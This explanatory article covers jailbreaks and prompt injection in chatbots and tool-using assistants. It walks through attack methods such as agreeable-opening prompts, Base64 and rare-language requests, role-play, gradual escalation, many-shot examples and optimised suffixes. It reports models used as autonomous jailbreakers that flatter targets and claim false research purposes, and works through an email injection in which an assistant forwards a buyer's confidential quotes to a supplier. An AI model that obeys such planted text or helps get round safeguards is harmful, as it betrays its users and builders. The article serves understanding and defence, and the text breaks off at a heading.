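# Jailbreaking and prompt injection in deployed chatbots, and why connecting them to work tools widens the attack surface

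## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections, and why do they work on language models?

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives an AI chatbot to get it to do something its makers have forbidden. A prompt injection is text that makes the model behind a chatbot follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the people who built or use it. Both work through ordinary language, so the attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, not a stolen password or a bug in the code. Jailbreaks are a concern for any chatbot the public can talk to, while prompt injection matters most for assistants that also read material from elsewhere, such as a mailbox, shared files or the web. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in, take something out or cause an action. An assistant's attack surface grows as it reads more outside material and can do more in response.

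### What the model receives

An assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly generates a likely next token. The company that trains the model, called the model developer, supplies it to an application builder, the company or team that turns it into a product. The developer and the builder are sometimes the same firm. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. The builder connects it to ordinary software that sends it text and acts on the text it returns.

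This software first gives the model the system prompt, the builder's standing instructions for every conversation. The user's messages follow, then any documents, search results or tool outputs the software has fetched. All the text the model works from at one moment is its context window. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Before the model runs, software converts the list into a single sequence, adding special tokens to mark where each message begins and whose it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for people who run such models themselves, describes the chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

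When a user types "summarise my unread mail", the application sends the model a system prompt of perhaps several hundred words, followed by the user's request. The system prompt describes the job, sets some rules and lists tools, including one that fetches unread messages and another that sends replies. The model cannot answer from this, so it generates a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names the mail-fetching tool. The software queries the mail server, appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool", and runs the model again on the whole conversation. The input now also includes the tool call and the full text of, say, six emails, with their signatures and any white-on-white text that a human reader would never notice, so strangers have written most of it. The model then produces a summary or another tool call, and the process repeats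 until the model ends its turn.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client of this kind with Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. Its instructions allowed it to send mail at the user's request but told it never to act on requests found inside emails. The researchers then asked it for a summary. One of the emails, from a colleague named Daniel who was planning a team-building event, asked for a quick reply to confirm receipt, and the model issued the command to send one. Daniel's email was not an attack, but someone who knew how the client worked could have put a harmful request in the same place.

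### Who attacks whom

When a chatbot reads an email or a web page, four parties contribute to the conversation: the model developer, the application builder, the user and the outside author who wrote that text. The outside author may not know that an assistant will read it, and the developers' published rules give this author no authority over the model. OpenAI ranks instructions by source and places tool outputs and quoted text at the bottom, under the label "No Authority". Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's Constitution*, allows only Anthropic, "operators" (its word for application builders) and users to instruct Claude. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should treat them as information about the email and not as commands.

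In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the rules of the model developer or the application builder, typically to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. In a direct prompt injection, the user attacks the application builder by typing something that displaces the builder's instructions, so that a translation service writes something other than translations or prints its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the outside author attacks the user. If Daniel had used his email to instruct the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an address of his choosing, the victim would have been the user, who had only asked for a summary.

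In practice, the two terms overlap. A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions has carried out both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, such as the system prompt. For Zverev and colleagues, jailbreaks are about harmful requests, whereas injection is about where a request comes from, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not resolve the problem of injection. That seems right, because sending the email in the mail example was harmless in itself, and the only problem was that the user had not asked for it.

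### The comparison with SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, abandoning a translation task. The prompt asked for a French translation of a text, but the text was itself an order to disregard the directions and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and pointed out that this was a security hole, since companies were already selling software that joined their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. Within the week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to recite its instructions and threaten the president.

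Willison chose the name "prompt injection" for its likeness to SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program might look up a user by inserting whatever a visitor types as a name directly into the code of a query. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the name and the database runs the rest as code. In Willison's example, the command deletes the table of users. Parameterised queries prevent this by putting a placeholder in the query and sending the name to the database separately. The database parses the query without the name, so nothing in the name can run as a command.

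Willison wanted the same arrangement in GPT-3, a parameterised prompt with one slot for instructions and others for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate slots, and that injections in the data slot still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update, he wrote that a parameterised prompt was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

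In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre rejected the comparison with SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, grants in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the two look alike at first. If a recruiter's software tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the candidate's data has become an instruction. But a database handles instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by enforcing that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that there is a good chance no one will ever fix prompt injection in that way, and that builders who expect such a fix will design their systems badly.

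The post instead compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On that view, they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and avoid using the model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

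The sources disagree less than the title suggests. Willison had years earlier given up on adapting the fix for SQL injection, and Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) had already called the weakness a fundamental property of current models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection but reaches much the same conclusion. It notes that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no such grammar, so the separation has to come from outside the model. The comparison with SQL injection accurately explains why prompt injection works, but it is misleading as a guide to fixing it.

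### Role markers are a learned convention

Chat models do, however, receive information about sources, in the tokens that mark each message as the user's or a tool's. An outside author cannot normally produce these tokens, because the application inserts them. But the tokens don't keep data separate from instructions the way a placeholder in a parameterised query does.

Role markers affect a model's output only as much as training has taught the model to respond to them. Early language models simply continued a text, so when given a sum to solve, they might continue with another sum. People got answers out of them by typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant" in front of each line, as in a play script. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens and trained models on conversations that contained them. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that models have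 no built-in special handling for roles. A marker is one more token in the sequence. Developers also train models to rank instructions by role, which helps, but a model only tends to follow the ranking, whereas a database engine applies its rule to every query. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats role labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

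Ye and colleagues found that models internally represent text that sounds like a user's as user text, even when it is marked as something else. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier, a "probe", to identify the role from the model's internal activations. The wording was the same in every version, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then gave four models real user messages falsely marked as tool output, the same marker that an injected command in a web page would carry. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have classified these messages as "tool". Instead, it gave "user" an average probability of 76–88% and "tool" never more than 20%.

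Attacks also succeeded more often when the probe read the command as more user-like. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to have an agent (an assistant that carries out several steps with tools) send a secret file to an outside server. They changed only the framing around the command, and some framings stated that the text came from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe reading was least user-like and 70% where it was most user-like. In a separate test, they inserted fake reasoning written in the style of a model's own. This worked in 61% of attempts, but in only 10% after they rephrased the same argument in a different style. The second test is better evidence that style itself affects success, because the argument stayed the same. The probe readings come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

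### How well models tell instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues had earlier measured the same weakness from models' outputs, with a test named SEP ("Should it be Executed or Processed?"). Each of its 9,160 cases consists of a task, some data and an unrelated question. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the question asks for the name for a group of crows. The answer, "murder", is unlikely to appear in a judgement of sentiment, so its presence in the output indicates that the model answered the question. Each case runs twice, once with the question among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the question in the data, where it should not. The separation score is the share of cases in which the telltale word was absent from the second run, counting only cases in which it appeared in the first.

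GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning that of the probes it answered as instructions, it also answered about four in five as data. The nine models ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%, and within a family the more capable model tended to score lower, perhaps because a weak model cannot manage two tasks at once. A prompt that marked off the data and told the model not to obey it raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes placed in the data and had helped to generate the test. The seven models other than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged only 52.6% with such prompts. Fine-tuning, or further training, raised their average to 95.5%, but the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

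These figures are now out of date, and they were never an entirely fair measure, because the test put the data in the user's message, where models are trained to follow instructions. *SecOPD* (2026) adds that counting telltale words can overstate the failures, since a model may quote an injected question without answering it. The test is still in use, and *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation of instructions from data into the model's architecture, uses it as its main measure.

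Models can confuse pasted text with the user's own words even when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models by asking them to edit a pasted text followed by a casual remark from the user. The remark contained no request and did not belong in the text, but every model sometimes included it, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model turned a comment about a bad night's sleep into the opening of a revised technical question. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32% for GPT-5.6. A blank line between the text and the remark made no significant difference for most models and made three worse. Explicit boundary markers around the pasted text cut the rates to 2% for Claude, 3% for Gemini and 11.7% for GPT-5.6, and an added instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought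 all three to zero.

Here the model mistakes the user's words for material, which is the reverse of an injection, where it mistakes material for orders. Still, the result fits what Ye and colleagues found. Remarks that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment typed below code, were mistaken for part of it far more often, at 56–65% for those three models. The zeros are encouraging for anyone who builds an editing tool, but they are little evidence of security, because nobody in the experiment was trying to defeat the markers.

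Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training cannot close the gap entirely. A model uses one shared table to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, so the word "send" starts out as the same vector in a system prompt and in a stranger's email. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, the lowest error rate an ideal judge can reach when identifying the source from such a representation is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of representations and 1 when the two never overlap, so the error rate is zero only when there is no overlap.

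For the initial vectors, overlap is certain. Deeper in the network, the representations also reflect position and context, including role markers, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. A sceptic could fairly object that this assumes most of what was in dispute. The formula also allows the error to be small, such as 1% at a TV of 0.98. But that figure is an average over typical text, and an attacker can search for wording that falls in the overlap. The experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest that such wording is not hard to find.

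The theorem applies only when a model processes trusted and untrusted text together and the result determines which actions are taken. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that encode the two separately, designs that structurally block untrusted text from influencing the computations that control actions, and systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a tool may run. If such a program controlled the send command, the mail assistant could still misread Daniel's request, but no email would go out.

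## How do users get a chatbot to break its own rules?

A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training. It does not need to disguise who is speaking, because users, unlike the sender of an email, are entitled to give the model instructions. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions but refuse some, such as requests for help with a weapon or a crime. Most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in this training to refuse, usually called safety training.

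### Two causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One, which they call "competing objectives", is that a model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. But in ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows an enthusiastic yes, so the most likely continuation is now the forbidden answer. Telling the model not to use the usual words of apology and refusal has a similar effect.

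The other cause is that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do, which Wei and colleagues call "mismatched generalization". Pretraining includes many languages, file formats and codes, whereas safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. A model may therefore understand a format in which it never learned to refuse requests. Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64 and answered some that it refused in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand them, which protected it from this attack.

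Wei and colleagues tested this idea by trying dozens of methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests adapted from the two developers' own safety tests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to start with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when told to start with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when the prompt banned the language of refusal, and none when the prompt reversed those rules to encourage apologies. These pairs are the best evidence for competing objectives, because the two versions of each prompt differed only in the part that was supposed to matter.

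The simple tricks worked much better in combination. Combining several, including Base64, succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On each model, each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one attack. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models or their training data, so they acknowledge that their evidence for the two causes is indirect.

They also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, since safety training has to cover each new ability. Later testing fits this fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributed the improvements to engineering effort specifically on safeguards.

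### Role-play and false context

In the first popular jailbreaks, users asked ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules. Role-play is mostly a case of competing objectives, because writing fiction is a legitimate task and a character who has just said that nothing is off limits is unlikely to refuse in the next line.

For *Do Anything Now*, named after the best known of these characters, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and often combined several techniques. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5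 and GPT-4 across the test questions, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

OpenAI responded, and on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023, about 71% of the collected prompts had success rates below 10%. But when Shen and colleagues reworded the most effective prompts, changing a tenth of the words, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update evidently blocked particular wordings better than the idea behind them. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless question put in the same way, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

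A user can also lie about why they want the information. *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test from March 2026, had one model attack three others in conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two of five conversations, both times after the first message. One message presented the request as graduate research and the other as a network stress test. The research story also worked immediately on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five conversations per model are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a simple lie could still be enough.

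Newer models often resist simpler attacks spread over several messages. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) describes an attack that gradually gives the model a false impression of the user's intentions. The attack had substantial success against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where earlier multi-turn methods failed almost entirely. Often the model declined the harmful request but offered an alternative that still contained usable information. The attack exploits these partial answers, which developers have encouraged and which help honest users more than a flat refusal does.

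The two causes explain deception less well than role-play. A model that helps someone who falsely claims to be a security tester may be applying its rules correctly to false information. Further training can make the model less likely to accept such claims, but this also makes it less helpful to real security testers, and training cannot give it a way to verify who is typing.

### Codes and rare languages

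Translation works for the same reason as Base64. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to nearly half of a set of unsafe requests when they were translated into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which have relatively little training text. In English the figure was under 1%. An attacker who could try several rare languages succeeded on about 79% of the requests. Hmong and Guarani worked less well because GPT-4's answers were more often unclear. The attack needs a language that the model can answer clearly in but where its safety training has little effect.

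These figures describe a model from 2023, and a developer can add safety training in Zulu once someone points out the gap. Anticipating every code, format and mixture of languages that a model can read is harder. Classifiers, separate models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or suspect, have the same problem, because a classifier that cannot read Base64 cannot recognise a dangerous request written in it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

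### Gradual escalation

A user can approach a request in small steps instead of disguising it. In Crescendo, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the user starts with an innocent question on a related topic and then asks the model to expand on parts of its own answers. The user barely mentions the real aim, and each message looks harmless on its own. Most of the objectionable material comes from the model, so checking the user's messages reveals little. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) cites a success rate of over 70% for the original attack.

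*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) links such conversations to both proposed causes. A model learns to follow a user's instructions from one message to the next, which competes with refusing, and safety training at the time included few long dialogues.

It is less clear whether multi-turn attacks succeed because they escalate gradually. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a model to persuade four others to break their rules over as many as five turns. Its successful attacks took only 1.2 to 1.4 turns on average, but training favored early success by giving a reward of 1/t for a jailbreak on turn t. The result shows that a good persuader often does not need a long conversation, but it does not show that escalation is useless. *ADVERSA* also found only one conversation in which the attacker met a firm refusal, changed its approach and then succeeded.

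A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even without escalation. A high success rate for multi-turn attacks may therefore reflect repeated attempts as much as gradual persuasion.

A user can also split a task between separate conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes outside testers who tried to get Fable to write code exploiting known software flaws. In ten sessions, they broke the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as writing a fix and a test for it, and never told Fable the overall aim. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows each of the requests,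 so it is debatable whether the testers jailbroke Fable.

### Hundreds of examples

Models can pick up a task from examples in the context window. A model given ten English sentences with French translations, and an eleventh without one, will usually translate the eleventh. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, uses this ability to get around safety training. The user pastes in a long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. The attack had only recently become practical, because the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023.

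The effect of adding examples follows a power law. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* plots a measure that falls as harmful answers become more likely. With n examples, it follows the form C·n^(−α), where C sets the starting level and α the rate of decline. Multiplying the number of examples by a fixed factor therefore always reduces the measure by the same proportion. If α were 0.5, going from 4 examples to 16 would halve it, and so would going from 16 to 64. The pattern continued up to hundreds of examples.

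The researchers found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples. This suggests that the attack relies on the model's ability to learn from context, which developers want to keep. That would also explain why further training helped so little. Schaeffer, a co-author, reports that fine-tuning raised the number of examples the attack needed but did not change the scaling law, so a user who could fit enough examples in the prompt could still succeed. Modifying the prompt before the model processed it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

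### Strings found by a computer

Some jailbreaks make no sense to a human reader. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that searches for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. It uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin with a compliant phrase, keeps the best swap and repeats. This automates the trick of asking for an agreeable opening. To run the search, an attacker needs access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But one string can work for many requests, and strings found on one model sometimes work on others. Strings found on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, nearly always worked on larger versions of Vicuna.

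*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces how these strings affect the model. A successful string dominates the information that reaches the role markers at the start of the assistant's turn, and the strings with the strongest effect worked on the widest range of requests. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success while barely affecting the model's usefulness.

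The strings now matter less for public chatbots. Filters can detect them easily because they look so unlike normal text, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* notes that the latest models resist them better.

### Other models as attackers

A user can now have one model persuade another to break its rules. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models, which plan in a hidden scratchpad before replying. A system prompt told each one to jailbreak another model. The attackers then worked unaided, in ten-turn conversations with each of nine target models, to get them to fulfil 70 harmful requests. They used flattery or rapport in 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%.

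The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum harm score. The most successful attacker, DeepSeek-R1, got such an answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and the least successful, Qwen3 235B, did so on 13%. Qwen often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes dropped its role as attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-harm answer to 2.86% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave such an answer to more than 4.3% of them. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of persuasion, because the attackers had many turns and the direct requests only one.

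The intention-deception attack worked even with the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker, which suggests that a good method can make up for a weak attacking model. Attacking models have safety training too, and in *ADVERSA* the attacker refused to take three of its ten possible turns against Gemini. Developers now use automated attackers themselves, and OpenAI trains its models against one named GPT-Red.

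### How often current models give in

The broadest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models in May 2026, using 2,006 single prompts on each model and a total of 6,986 attacks during longer conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against six of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
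|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Most of these models resisted attacks much less well in conversation than on single prompts, though Amazon's models did better. A low attack success rate on single prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is hard to jailbreak. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok. The type of conversation mattered less than the choice of model. Across all 15 models, role-play succeeded most often, in 29.89% of attacks, and Crescendo least often, in 20.04%.

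Conley and Chang deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product would have, so the percentages do not estimate what happens in normal use. They also counted attacks rather than conversations. There were nearly five attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be higher than the multi-turn figures. Models with downloadable weights are no safer. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, found weaknesses in all eight they tested.

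Developers report better results for newer models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused more often than its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreaks, even without production safeguards. OpenAI notes that this comparison puts the earlier models at a disadvantage, because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat them. Half the prompts, however, came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Astra also improved against adaptive attackers, which revise their approach in response to its answers. When the attacker gets n attempts in that test, the model passes only if it withstands all n, which is a sensible standard because a real attacker needs only one success.

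Anthropic reports that, with safeguards on, an automated attacker got Claude Fable 5.1 to give useful answers to two of 200 questions about offensive computer security. Both were among the 100 questions that also had legitimate uses, and the attacker failed on all 100 plainly harmful ones. Without the production safeguards, the model handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, so the low figure does not mean that the model itself had become uniformly stricter.

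No developer has shown that a model is immune to jailbreaking. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, although experts now need far longer to defeat the strongest safeguards.

### Harm to the public

A jailbreak that succeeds in a test is not necessarily dangerous. Wei and colleagues' example is a request for tools to cut down a stop sign. Shen and colleagues found the highest success rates, averaged over six models, for questions about political lobbying (85.5%) and legal opinions (79.4%). OpenAI's usage policy restricted both, but a legal opinion is much less dangerous than instructions for a weapon.

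How dangerous an answer is depends on how much it adds to what the user could already do. Under Anthropic's framework, a jailbreak's severity depends on this added capability, the number of harmful tasks the jailbreak works for, the effort needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. A trick that unlocks one piece of common knowledge is therefore minor, while an easily found method that unlocks expert help across many tasks is critical.

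Complicated jailbreaks can make a model less competent, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. The loss was smallest for the most capable models, whose help would be most valuable to someone planning serious harm. Reasoning tasks suffered more than factual recall. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not assume that jailbroken answers will be bad.

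### Harm to the business

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. A visitor, Chris Bakke, told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each answer a binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. Other visitors got it to write computer code. The dealer did not sell the car for a dollar, but screenshots of the conversation spread widely.

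Safety training teaches a model to recognise dangerous requests, and Bakke's request for a one-dollar car endangered no one. The rule he broke was the dealer's own, and a model learns such rules only if the application builder writes them in the system prompt. The same is true when people use a shop's assistant for homework or programming. The answers may be good, but the builder pays the model developer for them, and any mistakes appear under the shop's name.

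Models are trained to rank the builder's instructions above the user's, which protects the builder. OpenAI reports that in its tests of users trying to override higher-ranking instructions, GPT-6 Astra kept following those instructions 99.99% of the time. A current model should therefore be much harder to persuade to break an explicit rule than the dealer's chatbot was. The ranking does not help where the builder wrote no rule, and it does not stop a model from misunderstanding a vague one.

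Users also try to make chatbots reveal the system prompt. The model needs the prompt in its context window to follow it, so a model told to keep the prompt secret has to use the text without repeating it. A user may get around the ban by asking for a summary or a translation instead of a copy. In Conley and Chang's multi-turn tests, 31 of 75 attempts to extract the prompt succeeded (41.33%). This is a rough indication at best, because there were only five attempts per model and the models were not tested inside a real product.

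A convincing extracted system prompt may also be partly invented, since a model can generate plausible instructions as easily as it can repeat real ones, and usually only the builder can check. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by publishing its own chatbot's system prompts. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5* linked both to the official text and to what a jailbreaker known as Pliny said was the system prompt. For most builders, the damage from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. A password or the lowest price a salesperson may accept gives the user something to exploit, while an instruction to be polite does not.

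## How can an outsider give orders to someone else's assistant?

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text where the assistant will read it, without ever talking to the assistant. An ordinary request from the user then brings that text into the context window. The model treats the text as an instruction, and the assistant follows it by using a tool or changing its answer. The reply then hides what happened. Stopping any of the first four steps prevents the harm, while stopping the last one only lets the user find out about it.

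### One email, step by step

Suppose Maya buys supplies for a small hotel, and her AI assistant can search her mailbox and send mail. A salesman at a linen company wants to know what his rivals have quoted. He sends Maya a new price list and adds a paragraph worded like part of a tender procedure. In it, he writes that the buyer's assistant forwards competing quotes to a "comparison desk", and he gives his own address for the desk. A mail filter might catch the paragraph, but blocking unknown senders would not help because Maya does business with him.

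The next morning, Maya asks for a summary of her unread mail, and the software copies the salesman's email into the context window. If she had asked only about mail from her manager, the attack would have failed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions and avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A broad request brings in more text from strangers and makes an unexpected action look more like something the user wanted.

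The model now treats the paragraph as part of its task. If it had treated the paragraph as information about the email, Maya would have learned from the summary that the supplier was asking for its rivals' quotes, which she would have wanted to know.

Instead, the assistant searches the mailbox for quotes and emails them to the salesman. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks as combining a "source", a way to influence the assistant, with a "sink", a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source is the inbox and the sink is the send command. The quotes would have stayed private if the assistant could not send mail, or if a program outside the model had required Maya's approval for any message to a new address. But even without the send command, the salesman could have done damage by getting the assistant to describe his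 bid as the cheapest in its summary.

Maya reads that the linen company has sent a new price list. The summary doesn't mention that the assistant forwarded the quotes, perhaps because the paragraph included an instruction not to, or perhaps just because she asked about her mail and not about the assistant's actions. A short notice from the application itself that it had sent one email would have exposed the attack. Maya could not have recovered the quotes, but she could have warned the other bidders.

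Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that these logs are too long and complex for users to check effectively. In their public competition, attacks usually had to stay hidden from the user as well as succeed. In one scenario, a fake marketing email told the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks measure whether the injected action ran, but not whether the user could have noticed it in the reply.

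### The first systematic account

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* and gave the first systematic account of the attack. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper lists ways to deliver an injection, such as publishing it where a search engine will find it, emailing it, or tricking users into pasting it. The effects it lists could include data theft, fraud, biased answers and loss of service.

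Researchers tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, by opening web pages stored on their own computer and asking about them in the browser's sidebar. They put instructions for the chatbot in HTML comments, which a browser does not display. One page told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify a method. The chatbot made small talk, learned that the user was a journalist, and offered a link with the user's name encoded in it. Other injections made it deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize or avoid answers from *The New York Times*. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but such prompts worked when they came from a web page.

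Greshake and colleagues built mock applications with email, an address book and a memory to test attacks that needed more tools. In one attack, an email made the assistant forward the same malicious text to the user's contacts, so the text could spread from one assistant to the next. In another, the model saved part of an injection to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes, which restarted the attack. Attacks that planted comments in code to influence GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked much less well when the comments were part of a larger program.

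Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure success rates. The prompts often worked on the first attempt, but this is better evidence of how unprotected assistants were in 2023 than of how vulnerable they are today. Their list of delivery routes is more relevant to current assistants.

### Where the text gets in

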